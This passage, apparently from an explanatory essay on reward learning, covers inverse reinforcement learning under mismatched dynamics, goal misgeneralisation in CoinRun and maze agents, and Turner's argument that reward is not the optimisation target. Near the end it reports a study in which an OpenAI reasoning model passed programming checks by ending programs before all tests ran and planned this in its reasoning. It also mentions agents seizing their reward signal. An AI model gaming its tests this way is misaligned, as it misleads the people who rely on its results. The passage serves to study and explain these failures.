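The solution is g = 6 and w = 6, so the robot appears to value falling in the river as much as reaching the goal. A robot that planned with these rewards would cross even a collapsed bridge. The same method gave the right answer when the expert knew about the rain, but here it gives a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. More observations would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

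If the observer already knows the reward, it can infer the agent's belief instead. With g = 10 and w = −10, a robot that takes the wet bridge on 65% of trips must think the crossing succeeds with probability 0.98. Schwarzer and colleagues describe earlier work by Reddy and colleagues that uses tasks with known rewards to infer people's beliefs about the dynamics. Those beliefs can then help explain what people do on tasks where the reward is unknown.

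#### When the learner's environment differs

A learner may also have the wrong dynamics because it acts in a different environment from the expert. For example, a self-driving car may learn from recordings of a car with different brakes. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that is given how often the expert visits each state, but not the expert's dynamics. The learner searches for a policy that visits each state as often in its own environment as the expert does in the expert's, and for a state-only reward that explains this policy.

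They compare this learner with one that saw an expert act optimally in the learner's own environment. The difference in true reward between the two learners is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. To find d, one adds up the differences between the two environments' next-state probabilities for each state and action, and takes the largest total.

Viano and colleagues suggest using this bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the expert's environment must be. Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1 per step, so the total discounted reward is at most 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 then requires d to be no more than about 0.011, which means the simulator can misplace only about half a percentage point of probability for any action. The bound is tight, meaning that the loss is that large in some environments, but it can be far too pessimistic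 in others. For an expert in dry weather and a learner in the rain, the bound is 504, although the two routes differ by only 5.

Sometimes the learner can't match the expert. An expert that always takes the dry bridge falls in on 2% of trips and is never on the road. In the rain, a learner that always takes the bridge falls in on 30% of trips, and it can only fall in less often by using the road. Viano and colleagues give a condition for a match to exist and propose a more cautious method, in which the learner prepares for the worst dynamics within a set distance of its own. They report that this method performed more consistently than the standard one when the environments differed.

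### What a trained network learns to pursue

When developers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, they know the reward function because they wrote it. But the network's behaviour is tested only in the training environments, and many policies can be optimal there and differ elsewhere. If a robot trains only in dry weather, "always take the bridge" gets as much reward as "take the bridge if it is safe enough". The second policy gets more reward in the rain, but a robot sent there without further training or planning may have learned the first.

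Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this with neural networks. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places.

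The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but seems to use them for a different goal. They also found that the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it still had some influence on their behaviour.

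Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication by *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)*, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These levels play the same role as rainy days for someone observing the robot at the river, because "get the coin" and "go right" lead to different behaviour there. *CoinRun (2023)* reports that an agent also learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without reward information.

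Adding a little variety to training doesn't always help. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When the cheese appeared anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location, although it no longer predicted the reward perfectly. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

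In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is hard to call a mistake, because the training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.

#### Which goal the agent has

Even in CoinRun, the agent's new goal was ambiguous. It might have been "go right" or "go to the wall at the end", since the coin was always next to that wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right".

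But the agent also had a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to places just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to those values. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have reached a different answer from someone watching its behaviour, and neither answer would have matched the training reward.

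Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because we could describe the agent as a good planner whose goal is to go right, or as a bad planner whose goal is the coin but who can't recognise it in a new place. Langosco and colleagues choose between such descriptions by comparing the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal from a given list with the path's probability if the agent were following arbitrary rules. In one trial on a small grid, a simulated agent walked to the goal's old position, and the test correctly classified it as goal-directed with a probability of 99.99%. The test depends on the list of goals and on an assumption about how agents pursue them, and it quickly becomes impractical to compute for large environments.

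### Is reward the goal of training or of the agent?

The alignment researcher Alexander Turner argues more generally in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a reinforcement learning agent need not be trying to maximise reward, although textbooks often describe it that way. In the usual methods for training neural networks, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. If a high reward follows some actions, the algorithm strengthens the computations that produced them. The network may never receive the reward as an input, and it doesn't need to represent reward to earn it. What it ends up pursuing depends on which computations training happened to strengthen.

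CoinRun fits this account well. An agent that runs right and hits the coin gets a reward of 10, and the update strengthens its tendency to run right. Turner concludes that we shouldn't assume a capable agent will try to seize control of its own reward signal. It might, but only if training had produced computations directed at doing so.

Proofs that reinforcement learning algorithms converge to policies that maximise reward need strong conditions, usually including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Large networks never come close to this. Even if they did, the proofs would show only what the agent does in the training environments, not why it does it or what it would do after a change.

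A stronger reply is that Turner's argument shows only that an agent need not pursue reward, not that it is unlikely to. An agent with any other goal risks losing reward in some training environment, as the agent that learned to "go right" did once the coin moved. More varied training rules out more of these goals, whereas an agent that understands how it is scored and aims for a high score does well in every environment. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training methods could produce powerful systems of this kind.

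Research on language models provides some evidence for this reply. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was learning to solve programming tasks, with its solutions checked by automatic tests. The model found ways to pass without solving the tasks, such as ending the program before all the tests had run, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to do this. It was clearly using what it knew about how its work would be checked.

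But this doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward. In its training, passing the tests and earning reward always went together, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. To separate them, one could tell the model that a task is scored some other way, leave the tests in place, and see whether it tries to pass the tests or to score well.
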